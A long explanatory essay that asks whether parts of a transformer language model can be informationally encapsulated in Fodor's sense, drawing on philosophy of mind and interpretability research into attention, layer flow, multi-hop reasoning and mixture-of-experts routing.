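# Whether Components of a Transformer Can Be Informationally Encapsulated

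## What encapsulation means and how a transformer handles information

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some mental processes are informationally encapsulated, meaning that they work from their own input and stored rules and cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. The usual example is a visual illusion that persists after the viewer learns it is an illusion. Fodor held that perception and speech comprehension rely on encapsulated processes and that thinking does not. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed both claims ever since.

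The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It has no separate parts built in for grammar, arithmetic or reasoning. All its layers read from and add to one shared stream of numbers, and a mechanism called attention can bring in material from earlier in the text. Fodor asked what information vision can use while it does its work, and we can ask the same about any part of a transformer. Experiments on trained models bear on this question, but their results are easy to misread because "module" covers several properties that need not occur together.

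### Fodor's nine marks

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, set out to revive faculty psychology, the old view that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms. The mechanisms that interested him most, which he called modules, have nine typical features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists them in Fodor's order:

1. Domain specificity: the process handles only a narrow class of inputs or questions.
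2. Mandatory operation: it starts whenever its trigger appears and runs to completion.
3. Limited central access: the rest of the mind receives its result but little of the work that led there.
4. Speed: it takes about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information held elsewhere.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers everyday categories such as "dog" or "chair", and no theoretical ones such as "proton".
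7. Fixed neural architecture: it runs on its own, fairly compact piece of brain tissue.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage produces a specific, recognisable deficit.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on roughly the same schedule in everyone, as first words do at around twelve months.

Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these features "to some interesting extent", and he did not mean the list as a definition. He called encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. Many people who use his vocabulary disagree. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, reports that some psychologists treat encapsulation as the essence of a module, another treats domain specificity as the essence, and some evolutionary psychologists deny that modules are encapsulated at all. Butterfill also objects that a list of features gives no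 reason why those features should occur together, so it cannot settle whether a system with five of them is a module, a near-module or something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers partial explanations for the cluster. A process with little information to consult will tend to be fast, and a process that the organism's goals do not influence will run whether or not the organism wants it to. But these are tendencies in evolved brains. A transformer gets its internal organisation from training on text, and nobody has shown that training ties the same features together. So evidence that part of a model is specialised or automatic is not yet evidence that it is encapsulated.

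### Encapsulation and its neighbours

A process is informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the system while handling its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal, even to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal. The process that produces the visual impression of length does not use this knowledge.

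Fodor allowed a module its own store of information, so "elsewhere" means outside that store. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database. Its operations can draw on that database and on the current stimulation, but at least some information available to other cognitive processes stays out of reach. A module for parsing English would constantly consult its own grammar and vocabulary of English without breaching encapsulation. "Input" must also mean less than everything a process draws on while it runs, since otherwise every process would count as encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes that broad reading for this reason. The restriction matters much more for a transformer than for people, in whom one can usually tell the light that falls on the eye from the beliefs of the person looking.

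Being encapsulated is also different from being simple. On Fodor's account, reflexes involve no inference and are unaffected by what the organism believes and wants. For example, you blink if an old friend's finger comes at your eye fast enough, however sure you are that the friend would never poke you. Perception is like thinking in that it takes a good deal of inference to get from patterns of light to a scene with objects in it. But Fodor argued that perception is like the blink in being unaffected by beliefs and wants. Cognitive scientists had shown that perception was inferential and concluded too quickly that it was open to everything the perceiver knew. It is possible to make the same mistake about a neural network, where an intricate computation may still draw on very little information.

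According to *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026), domain specificity limits the inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation limits the information it can use once processing has begun. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban) compares a module to a pipe. Domain specificity concerns what can enter at the mouth, and encapsulation concerns whether anything outside can affect what happens further along. Systems for recognising faces are a standard candidate for domain specificity in people. A face recogniser that responded only to faces, but could use everything the person knows about who is likely to be in the room, would be fully domain-specific and not encapsulated at all.

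A process is mandatory if a person cannot control whether it runs. English speakers, for example, cannot hear an English sentence as mere noise, however hard they try. A process can also be mandatory without being encapsulated. Getting a joke is involuntary, but it may draw on almost anything a person knows.

Limited central access restricts the flow of information out of a mechanism. When someone listens to speech, for example, their brain probably builds a series of representations of the sounds, words and grammar, but they become aware only of the last one, the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes encapsulation and limited access as two sides of one coin, since encapsulation restricts the flow of information into a mechanism. But an inability to report a process does not show what information the process could use. A chess player may be unable to explain how a good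 move came to mind, although finding it drew on years of accumulated knowledge and a view of the whole board.

A process is dissociable if it can be damaged with little effect on others. Dissociability combines Fodor's points about brain tissue and breakdown. For example, some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but keep most of the rest of their vision. Such cases are good evidence for separate machinery, but they provide much less evidence about what information that machinery used when it was intact.

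### Weaker forms of the idea

People often equate encapsulation with cognitive impenetrability, a property proposed by Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist whose work Fodor drew on. A process is cognitively impenetrable if beliefs, goals and other central states do not directly influence it, even if it uses other information from outside. Every encapsulated process is impenetrable, but the reverse is not true. The McGurk effect illustrates the difference. People who watch a video of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" tend to hear "da". Speech perception therefore seems to use visual information, though what the listener believes about the recording might still not affect it. Whether this breaches encapsulation depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If speech perception is a single system that takes in both sound and sight, there is no breach, because the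 visual information is part of the system's own input.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers also weakened the notion of encapsulation, to defend the idea that the whole mind, including reasoning, is modular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished two scopes. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation, which is Fodor's sense, cannot draw on any information held outside it. A system with wide-scope encapsulation can draw on some outside information, but not all of it. Wide-scope encapsulation is so easy to achieve that a reasoning system with access to nine-tenths of a person's memory would qualify, and critics have replied that such a system is unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Fodor's notion is still narrow-scope even though he sometimes wrote that perception has access to "some but not all" background knowledge, because in his picture the module's own database contains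 the accessible part.

In 2005, Richard Samuels distinguished between having access to information and using it, a distinction that matters at least as much for machines as for people. He was answering the argument that no mind can search through everything it knows each time it makes a decision, so mental processes must lack access to most of what the mind knows. Samuels replied that this conclusion does not follow, because a process with access to an entire store of information may use only a small part of it on any occasion, just as a reader with access to a whole library may take down only two books. A record of what a process used is therefore weak evidence about what it could have used.

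David Caplan of the Montreal Neurological Institute raised a related worry in a commentary published alongside Fodor's summary of his book. He suggested that systems for grammar might look encapsulated only because so little general knowledge bears on grammatical structure. Knowing about cooking or politics, for example, hardly ever helps a person identify a clause. If Caplan is right, these systems ignore most knowledge because it is irrelevant, and no barrier keeps it out.

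To answer Caplan, an experiment has to offer the process information that would help it and that the system demonstrably has. Ken Cheng's 1986 work on rats, which Butterfill discusses for other reasons, has roughly this form. Rats normally use both the shape of their surroundings and distinctive features in them. Cheng found that disoriented rats relied on shape alone to work out where they were, even when the shape fit two places and a feature would have settled which was right. He explained this by proposing a module for location that takes only geometric information. Other researchers have challenged the findings, but the design is a good model because it tests whether one process fails to use helpful information that other processes in the same animal use.

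### The dispute over human vision

Encapsulation is disputed even for human vision, which Fodor thought was the clearest case. Experimenters have reported that desirable objects look closer to people, and that knowing what an object is affects the colour people see in a grey picture of it. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. Sceptics answer that many such effects arise in judgement, memory or attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the heavy ball's effect disappeared when researchers repeated the test and told participants to go strictly by how far away the target looked, and the evidence against encapsulated vision is weaker than critics of encapsulation suppose. Samuels describes the matter as still unsettled in 2026.

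The ball-throwing case depends on a distinction that also applies to neural networks. A process is penetrated if outside information changes how it works, and overridden if it works as before but later processing changes the final answer. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will say they are equal even though they still look unequal, so this is overriding. Neither a person's answer nor a language model's is enough on its own to tell overriding from penetration.

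Fodor used the distinction to set three conditions for a genuine counterexample. First, the information that makes the difference must come from outside the module's own database. Showing that people hear real words better than nonsense words would not count, because a language module would include a vocabulary. Second, the effect must occur in perception itself and not in a later judgement. Third, the process under test must be the one people ordinarily use, not a backup for when, say, a recording is too noisy to make out. Without conditions like these, almost any influence on behaviour would refute Fodor. One could still object that they are conveniently strict, and he conceded that designing experiments to meet them might take psychologists the next twenty years.

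The Müller-Lyer illusion is stronger in some populations than in others, and adults in some hunter-gatherer societies barely experience it. Long experience, perhaps in childhood, seems to shape the visual system. This is compatible with encapsulation, which concerns what information a process can use while it runs. A lifetime among rectangular buildings might change how the process works, even if a newly learned fact might not.

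### Why Fodor thought belief could not be encapsulated

Fodor's claim about thinking rests on an argument about how people form beliefs, a process he called the fixation of belief. He took scientific reasoning as his model and found two features in it.

General reasoning is isotropic, meaning that anything one knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. In principle, a fact about botany could bear on a question in astronomy. Butterfill gives an everyday example in which Sarah's absence from a conference is decent evidence that she is ill, until you learn that she could not resist a visit to a cheese factory. Nobody listing the facts relevant to illness in advance would have included the cheese factory.

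Belief fixation is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, which means that how well supported a belief is depends partly on properties of one's beliefs as a whole. This differs from isotropy, which means that any single belief might matter. For example, when two explanations fit the same facts, people tend to prefer the one that is simpler or that makes them give up less of what they already believe. Judging how much they would have to give up requires considering all of their beliefs.

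An encapsulated process cannot have either feature. It can use only the information in its own store, so it cannot consult every fact that might be relevant or respond to properties of the belief system as a whole. Fodor concluded that the systems that fix belief are not modular. His critics can deny that ordinary thinking draws on information as widely as science does, but his argument requires only that it draw on information fairly widely. Carruthers dropped the requirement that modules be strictly encapsulated, which lets him keep the term "module" but does not challenge Fodor's conclusion about strict encapsulation.

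Fodor found this conclusion depressing. He thought science makes progress on complicated things when researchers can study a part separately and the part behaves in isolation much as it does in place. This is possible for modules but not for central systems. Whether parts can be studied this way also matters to researchers who try to explain a language model by examining its components.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

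Suppose a language model has received the words "The boats near the bridge" and has to predict the next word. "Are" or "were" would fit. "Is" would be wrong, even though the nearest noun, "bridge", is singular.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model works with. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and here each of the five words is one token. The model looks up each token in a table learned in training and retrieves a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. These five vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the start, the vector for "boats" reflects only that word and contains nothing about a bridge. The model also has some way of tracking the order of the tokens.

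The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In the standard design, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Learned weights determine how much information each position takes from the others. In models that generate text, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions.

A head does this by computing three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, each with its own learned table of numbers. They are the query, the key and the value. For the position of "bridge", the head multiplies that position's query with the key of each available position, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one score per position. It divides the scores by a constant and converts them into positive weights that sum to one:

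weight of position *j* for position *i* = exp(*qᵢ · kⱼ* / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available positions

Here *q* and *k* are the query and the key, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The head then averages the values using these weights, passes the average through a final learned table, and adds the result to the residual stream at "bridge".

In the example, one head might have weights that give a high score to the plural subject of the sentence when the current position is a noun near a missing verb. Most of its attention would fall on "boats", and it would add to the stream at "bridge" something that amounts to "the subject is plural". A real model probably spreads this job over several heads and layers, but its heads do move information from one position to another in this way.

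The second part of the layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the residual stream at one position without looking at other positions. It multiplies the vector by a large learned table to get a longer list of values, one for each of its neurons. It then applies a simple function that suppresses some values and lets others through, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. The layer again adds its output to the stream. For example, an early MLP layer might add information about things that float at the position of "boats", and a late one might use the information "the subject is plural" at the position of "bridge" to make plural verbs more likely.

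Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. A component can cancel an earlier output by adding its opposite, but no component clears the stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "bridge" with every token in its vocabulary and assigns each a probability, which should be high for "are" and "were". A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, which produces a prediction of the next token. To write a longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the end and makes another pass.

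A transformer therefore holds information in two places, its weights and its context. The weights are the tables of numbers learned in training, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one forward pass to the next. (They are different from attention weights, which each head computes afresh.) The context is all the text or other input that the model has received or produced so far, together with the vectors that the model computes from it. Training roughly corresponds to the years that tune a person's eyesight, and a sentence in the prompt corresponds to the ruler. If someone writes "treat every noun as singular" above the words about the boats, attention can carry that instruction to the position where the model has to choose the verb.

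### Why this looks like the wrong architecture for modules

Heads and MLP layers put their intermediate results in the residual stream, where later components can read them, so they have little in common with a special-purpose computer that has a private database and outputs only its final results. Attention allows a remark on the first page of a document to influence a word on the fiftieth, and the design does not fix in advance which remarks will be relevant to which words. This is close to what Fodor meant by isotropic. Attention also faintly resembles his Quinean property, since a head's weights must sum to one and each depends on the scores of all the available positions, although this is far from weighing the simplicity of a theory. Fodor described the higher faculties as systems in which "information flows every which way", which is also adequate as a first description of a transformer.

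Yet parts that share a medium can still be specialised. In 2005 Clark Barrett proposed a model of the mind in which many systems send their outputs to one shared workspace and each specialised system responds only to the items that fit it, as an enzyme binds only certain molecules. Barrett and Kurzban accordingly distinguish the information a mechanism can access from the information it will process, and they think many mechanisms can access a wide range of information but process only a narrow range. A transformer's components may well work this way. Each has its own learned tables, which look rather like a proprietary database, and each responds more to some patterns in the stream than to others.

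Narrow processing of this kind would make a component specialised, and perhaps encapsulated in Carruthers's weak sense. It is harder to say whether the component could be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense. Barrett and Kurzban note that the line between a mechanism's input and outside influences on it blurs once one stops thinking of the mechanism as a pipe. An MLP layer receives the word at its position, the user's instructions and the results of earlier layers mixed together in a single vector, so whether it is encapsulated depends partly on whether one counts that vector as its input or as a central store.

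## What the wiring lets a component read

Applying Fodor's definition to a transformer requires first deciding what counts as a component's input and what counts as information held elsewhere. If whatever a head reads from the residual stream is its input, then every head in every transformer is encapsulated, because each uses only its input and its own learned weights. A pocket calculator is encapsulated by the same standard. If the stream is instead a central store where all the parts of the model post their results, then no head is encapsulated, because every head constantly reads from that store. This includes even a head that only copies the previous word regardless of what the text is about.

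Each reading classifies every component the same way before anyone has examined a model, so neither is much use. The problem is that both treat the vector as a single thing. At "bridge" in the earlier example, the stream may carry the word itself, the fact that the subject is plural, something about the topic, and a trace of an instruction from the first line of the prompt. For a process that selects the form of the verb, the fact that the subject is plural is input in Fodor's sense, while the instruction is information from elsewhere, even though both arrive in the same vector. So we have to define a component's input by the task it performs.

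### Which component, and how to test it

The answer also depends on the size of the component. A single attention head is the easiest to examine, but it only scores positions and averages vectors, so an encapsulated head would be closer to a reflex than to one of Fodor's modules, which carry out long inferences. A whole layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons that perform unrelated computations. Almost any change to the prompt will alter something in the layer, so it will look unencapsulated even if one of its heads is encapsulated.

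A circuit, a set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable task, comes closest to what Fodor had in mind. But the researcher decides where the circuit ends, and this affects whether it counts as encapsulated. The user's instruction is an outside influence if the circuit excludes the head that brings it in, but arguably part of the input if the circuit includes that head. The McGurk effect raised the same difficulty for speech perception. The question barely arises for an entire forward pass, because the context is the input, the weights are the stored information, and the model contains nothing else that the pass could be cut off from.

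Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, are pessimistic about finding modules at all. They point out that a large network that looks like one general system from the outside could contain two smaller ones, each with its own task, plus a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. They think this possibility trivialises modularity, since neither anatomy nor behaviour can easily confirm it or rule it out. They are right that being a single network doesn't show whether a system has modules. But their worry is about whether two tasks have separate machinery, while encapsulation is about what information the machinery can use. Researchers can also intervene inside a model far more freely than inside a brain.

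One can test whether a component is encapsulated by holding its domain input fixed, varying the rest of the context, and checking whether its computation changes. For example, one could run "The boats near the bridge" alone and again after the instruction "treat every noun as singular", then compare the attention weights and outputs of the heads that carry the subject's number to "bridge". If these barely change but the model still writes "is", something later in the model has overridden them.

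For this test, the added information must be relevant to the task, and researchers must show that the model can use it. Otherwise, Caplan's objection applies. Nearly every vector in the stream shifts slightly when the prompt changes, so the size of a shift is only informative when compared with another, such as the shift caused by replacing "boats" with "boat". A component's output may also change only because it received different input from an earlier component. Researchers can check this by patching, which means copying a vector recorded in one run into another. If restoring the original information about the subject removes the difference, the instruction had its effect at an earlier component.

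Even a clean result shows only that the component did not use the information in the contexts tested. As Samuels argued, the component might still have had access to that information. The wiring can provide stronger evidence, because it prevents some information from reaching some components in any context, whatever the weights are.

### Later words and earlier readings

The causal mask lets each position take information only from itself and earlier positions. Training requires it, since a model with access to the next token would not have to predict it. The mask applies in every layer. In the first layer, the output at position 500 depends only on the first 500 tokens. The second layer at that position uses only first-layer outputs from positions 1 to 500, which also depend only on those tokens, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Everything the model computes at position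 500 therefore depends only on the first 500 tokens.

An instruction placed after a passage cannot alter the model's first reading of it, though it can lead the model to override that reading later. In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb and old people are the crew. At "man", the model has only seen "The old man" and will very probably treat the word as a noun. The vectors at "man" do not change when the model processes "the boats". The software normally stores the keys and values for that position and reuses them unchanged. The model has to work out the correct reading at later positions, partly from stored vectors that reflect the wrong one.

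The causal mask keeps each position from drawing on later text, whatever its subject. This is a limit on timing, which every perceptual system shares, since none can use information it has yet to receive. If a passage is repeated after an instruction, every position in the second copy can draw on the instruction, and putting the instruction before a single copy has the same effect. The mask therefore has only a limited resemblance to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists when the viewer looks again already knowing the lengths of the lines. The mask is also optional, since models built to analyse text rather than write it, such as Google's BERT, let attention run in both directions.

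A second copy does seem to help. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models for sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, and made them answer immediately, without written working. When the prompt repeated the question five times, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 64.7% to 84.7%. One explanation is that in the second copy, the model can use the end of the question when it processes the start. But on related questions, Greenblatt found that filler, such as counting from 1 to 300, works about as well as repeats, so some of the gain may come from having more positions at which to compute.

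### Late results and early layers

Within a pass, results only move up through the layers. A head in layer 10 reads the stream as layers 1 to 9 left it, both at its own position and at earlier ones. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out that standard attention therefore never gives lower layers access to the deeper computation at earlier tokens, even the one just before. Results can return to the lower layers only through the text the model writes. According to de Rosa, Pearce and Langford (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack, and the model discards the top-layer vector that produced it. This channel is narrow because, with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector has thousands of entries.

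The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of the measure correlates strongly with layer count across models with public weights.

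#### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to retrieve John Lennon, the "bridge" between the two facts, and then use him to retrieve Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 such questions and studied six models. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, since it might have guessed those. To see what a vector contained, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe whatever stood at that position. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge first became detectable around layer 9, at the end of the first description (here, "the performer of Imagine"). The final answer first became detectable around layer 13 or 14, at the end of the question.

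Biran and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. They suspected that the bridge had arrived at layers that no longer held the second fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the pass continue. At least one such transplant produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position. This range is generous because they tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. The direct evidence about timing is mixed, since on average the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

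Later work suggests that a transformer's ability to combine two facts depends on which layers hold the second fact and in what form they can use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and some two-step combinations of them. The model learned all the single facts and could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. It failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. In those failures the lower layers still produced the right bridge, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the same layers ran twice, and the model generalised to the questions it had failed.

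An experiment in Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) comes closer to Fodor's question. Like Cheng's study of rats, it looks at a process that fails to use relevant information the system demonstrably has. Shi further trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on altered facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new facts correctly at least 97% of the time. But they were right only about 30% of the time when a question depended on the new fact without asking for it, such as who is head of state of that person's country.

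Shi traced the failure to a vector in the middle layers, where the second step reads the bridge. In one model, after ordinary training on the new fact, this vector was still closer to the old entity than to the new one in most cases. Replacing it with the model's own vector for the new entity raised that model's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. In a separate test on unaltered models, inserting the right entity helped in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones.

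So one process in a model can have information that another cannot use. But this barrier depended on where training had put the fact. Shi also tried a training method that pulls the middle-layer vector towards the model's own representation of "Japan". With this method, one model's accuracy on the two-step questions reached 71%, against 54% for the same model on the unaltered facts. Human perception seems different, at least on Fodor's account, because the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal however people learn their lengths. The way a model learns a fact matters in other studies too. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could not combine two invented facts learned in further training, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they already knew.

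Models do not always work through the steps of a question in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found no reversal on two-step questions, but on four-step questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was detectable at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge only at layer 5.6. They suggest that the lower layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. This is compatible with one-way flow, but it means a model may sometimes reach an answer without going through the chain a person would use.

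#### How far the limit has moved

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing anything down. Greenblatt tested models on questions where each fact is needed to find the next. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of three-step questions. All the models were at or near chance on four steps. Subramani reported an informal test of 24 prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five steps and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, two or three. One question went from Belgrade to its airport, to the inventor the airport is named after, to the number of letters in his surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30% of them.

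Depth accounts for part of this. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues) found that the number of layers a small model needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. But *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) found that the best models tested combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country and in only 5% when it was a year. The wiring is the same for countries and years, so training must explain that difference. A model can also get round the limit by writing down the intermediate answer. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that this cuts the remaining failures of mid-sized models three- to fivefold.

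Some newer designs relax the one-way flow. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes through the same layers again. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. On the second pass, the weights of layer 1 process the top layer's output. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra loops part of its network. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*). Subramani suspects that looping helps explain Astra's results, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. De Rosa and colleagues go further and feed the top-layer vector at one position into the bottom of the stack at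 the next position.

In the standard design, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, and this one-way flow is the limit most like Fodor's encapsulation. Suppose a model reads a contract and works out in its upper layers that "the party" means the buyer. When "the party" appears again, the lower layers at the new position cannot use this conclusion, even though it is relevant and the system holds it. Fodor thought perception was closed to the perceiver's conclusions in much the same way. But the lower layers can still read the earlier text in a less processed form, including any instructions, so one-way flow closes them only to what the higher layers have worked out. The barrier depends on how much processing a piece of information took, not on its subject. The upper layers at the new position can use the conclusion later in the same pass.

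### Attention with a limited reach

Many models also restrict how far back some of their heads can read. In a sliding-window layer, a head can draw only on a fixed number of recent positions. Google's Gemma 3 models of 2025 have five such layers for each layer with unrestricted attention, and most of the models use a window of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from the same year, alternate the two types of layer and use a window of 128 tokens. The main purpose of these windows is to save memory and computation on long texts.

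Stacking these layers extends their reach. If each layer has a window of 1,024 tokens, including the current one, it can copy information from up to 1,023 positions back. The next layer can copy that information forward again, so five layers reach back 5,115 positions. A layer with unrestricted attention then makes the whole context available. After that, the vector at any position may contain information from the first line of the prompt, and even a head with a very short window can use it.

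In the layers of a Gemma 3 model that come before the first one with unrestricted attention, an instruction 10,000 tokens back cannot affect the processing of the current word. This limit depends on distance, so moving the instruction close enough removes it, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion persists however close a ruler is to the lines.

Passing information along in this way can hurt performance on long texts. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a trained transformer's attention layers with either sliding-window layers or state-space layers, which keep a summary of all the earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. On tests with long texts, the models with state-space layers did at least 5.5% better in relative terms, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory. A state-space layer has no cut-off point, but it loses detail as the text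 gets longer because its memory is limited. A relevant instruction may well survive that loss, so a state-space layer is also a poor candidate for encapsulation.

### Experts that receive the whole vector

Mixture-of-experts models sound more modular than other transformers. In these models, many alternative MLPs, the "experts", take the place of a single MLP layer. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects a few of them, say 8 out of 128. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs:

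output = the sum, over the selected experts *e*, of *g*ₑ(*x*) × *E*ₑ(*x*)

Here *x* is the vector at the current position, *E*ₑ(*x*) is the output of expert *e* for that vector, and *g*ₑ(*x*) is the weight the router gives that expert.

An expert is domain-specific in Barrett and Kurzban's sense if the router sends it mostly computer code, because this restricts which inputs it receives. But each selected expert receives the whole of *x*, including anything earlier attention heads have brought in, such as the user's instruction, the topic of the conversation or a fact from another page.

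The router receives the same vector, which already includes information about the context, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. Raschka makes this point about a related design, Mixture-of-Recursions, whose router decides how many times a token passes through a shared set of layers. An expert's output goes back into the shared stream, where all later components can read it. The two sealed networks that Chemla and Nefdt imagine would instead each need their own stream and attention heads. To be encapsulated, an expert would need weights that filter out everything in *x* except the information for its task. Routing does not ensure this, although training might.

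## What trained weights ignore and what a prompt can change

An attention head has to filter the stream, because the vectors it computes are much shorter than the vector it reads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the algebra. The learned tables that produce a head's query, key and value are matrices, which multiply the stream's vector *x* at each position:

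query = *Qx*, key = *Kx*, value = *Vx*

A fourth matrix, *O*, turns the weighted average of the values into the head's output. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, *x* has 768 entries, while the query, the key and the value have 64 each.

For example, suppose the residual stream had three entries and a map computed the single number 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. Changing *x*₃ would not affect the output. Neither would adding 1 to *x*₁ and 2 to *x*₂, because the two effects cancel. The vector can change in three independent directions, but the map responds to only one of them.

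In the same way, *Q*, *K* and *V* in GPT-2 small each produce 64 numbers, so each matrix responds to at most 64 independent directions and ignores at least 704 of the stream's 768. The three matrices may respond to different directions, but together they respond to at most 3 × 64 = 192. These directions and their combinations make up the head's read subspace. The remaining directions, at least 576, affect none of the three matrices. If an instruction changes the stream only along the remaining directions, the head's attention weights and output do not change, apart from an effect of normalisation. The ignored share tends to be greater in larger models. With a stream of 10,000 dimensions and heads of 128, a head ignores at least 96% of the directions.

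So a component can have access to the whole stream and use little of it. But the calculation only shows that there is a limit on how much a head reads, and doesn't show what information it reads. If a change to the stream pointed in a random direction, on average a quarter of its squared length would still fall within a 192-dimensional read subspace. Only training can put the subject's grammatical number inside that subspace and instructions outside it.

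A whole attention or MLP layer can respond to every direction in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, and their query matrices alone can cover all 768 dimensions of the stream. An MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions, so it can also cover them all, although each neuron responds to only one direction.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that *Q* and *K* determine where a head attends, while *V* and *O* separately determine what it copies. A head's attention could therefore be encapsulated even if its output is not. For example, a head could always attend to the previous word, whatever the text is about, and still copy a value that contains a lot of information about the context.

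### How other information gets in

Information outside the read subspace can still affect a head through normalisation. Before a head reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The subtraction, scale and shift can be treated as part of the head's own matrices, so the count of 576 still holds, but the division depends on the whole vector.

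Suppose a head scores "boats" at 4 and "bridge" at 3, which gives "boats" 73% of the attention that the two words share. If something irrelevant doubles the standard deviation of the vector at "boats" without changing its component in the read subspace, then, leaving aside the learned shift, the key is half as large, the score drops to 2, and "boats" gets 27%. This can change an answer, but it conveys just one number per position. An instruction may therefore shift the head's attention without the head receiving any information about what the instruction was.

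The second problem is that features share directions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "the subject is plural". A stream of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a model seems to need far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models appear to fit in the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

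Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so one unrelated feature would barely disturb a head that reads whether the subject is singular or plural. But if 100 equally strong unrelated features were active at once, their overlaps would typically add up to about 0.36 times the strength of the feature the head reads. I would not count most of this crosstalk as a breach of encapsulation in Fodor's sense, because it changes the head's output without bearing on the subject's number. It does make experiments harder to interpret, because changing the prompt can change a head's output even if the head makes no use of the prompt's content.

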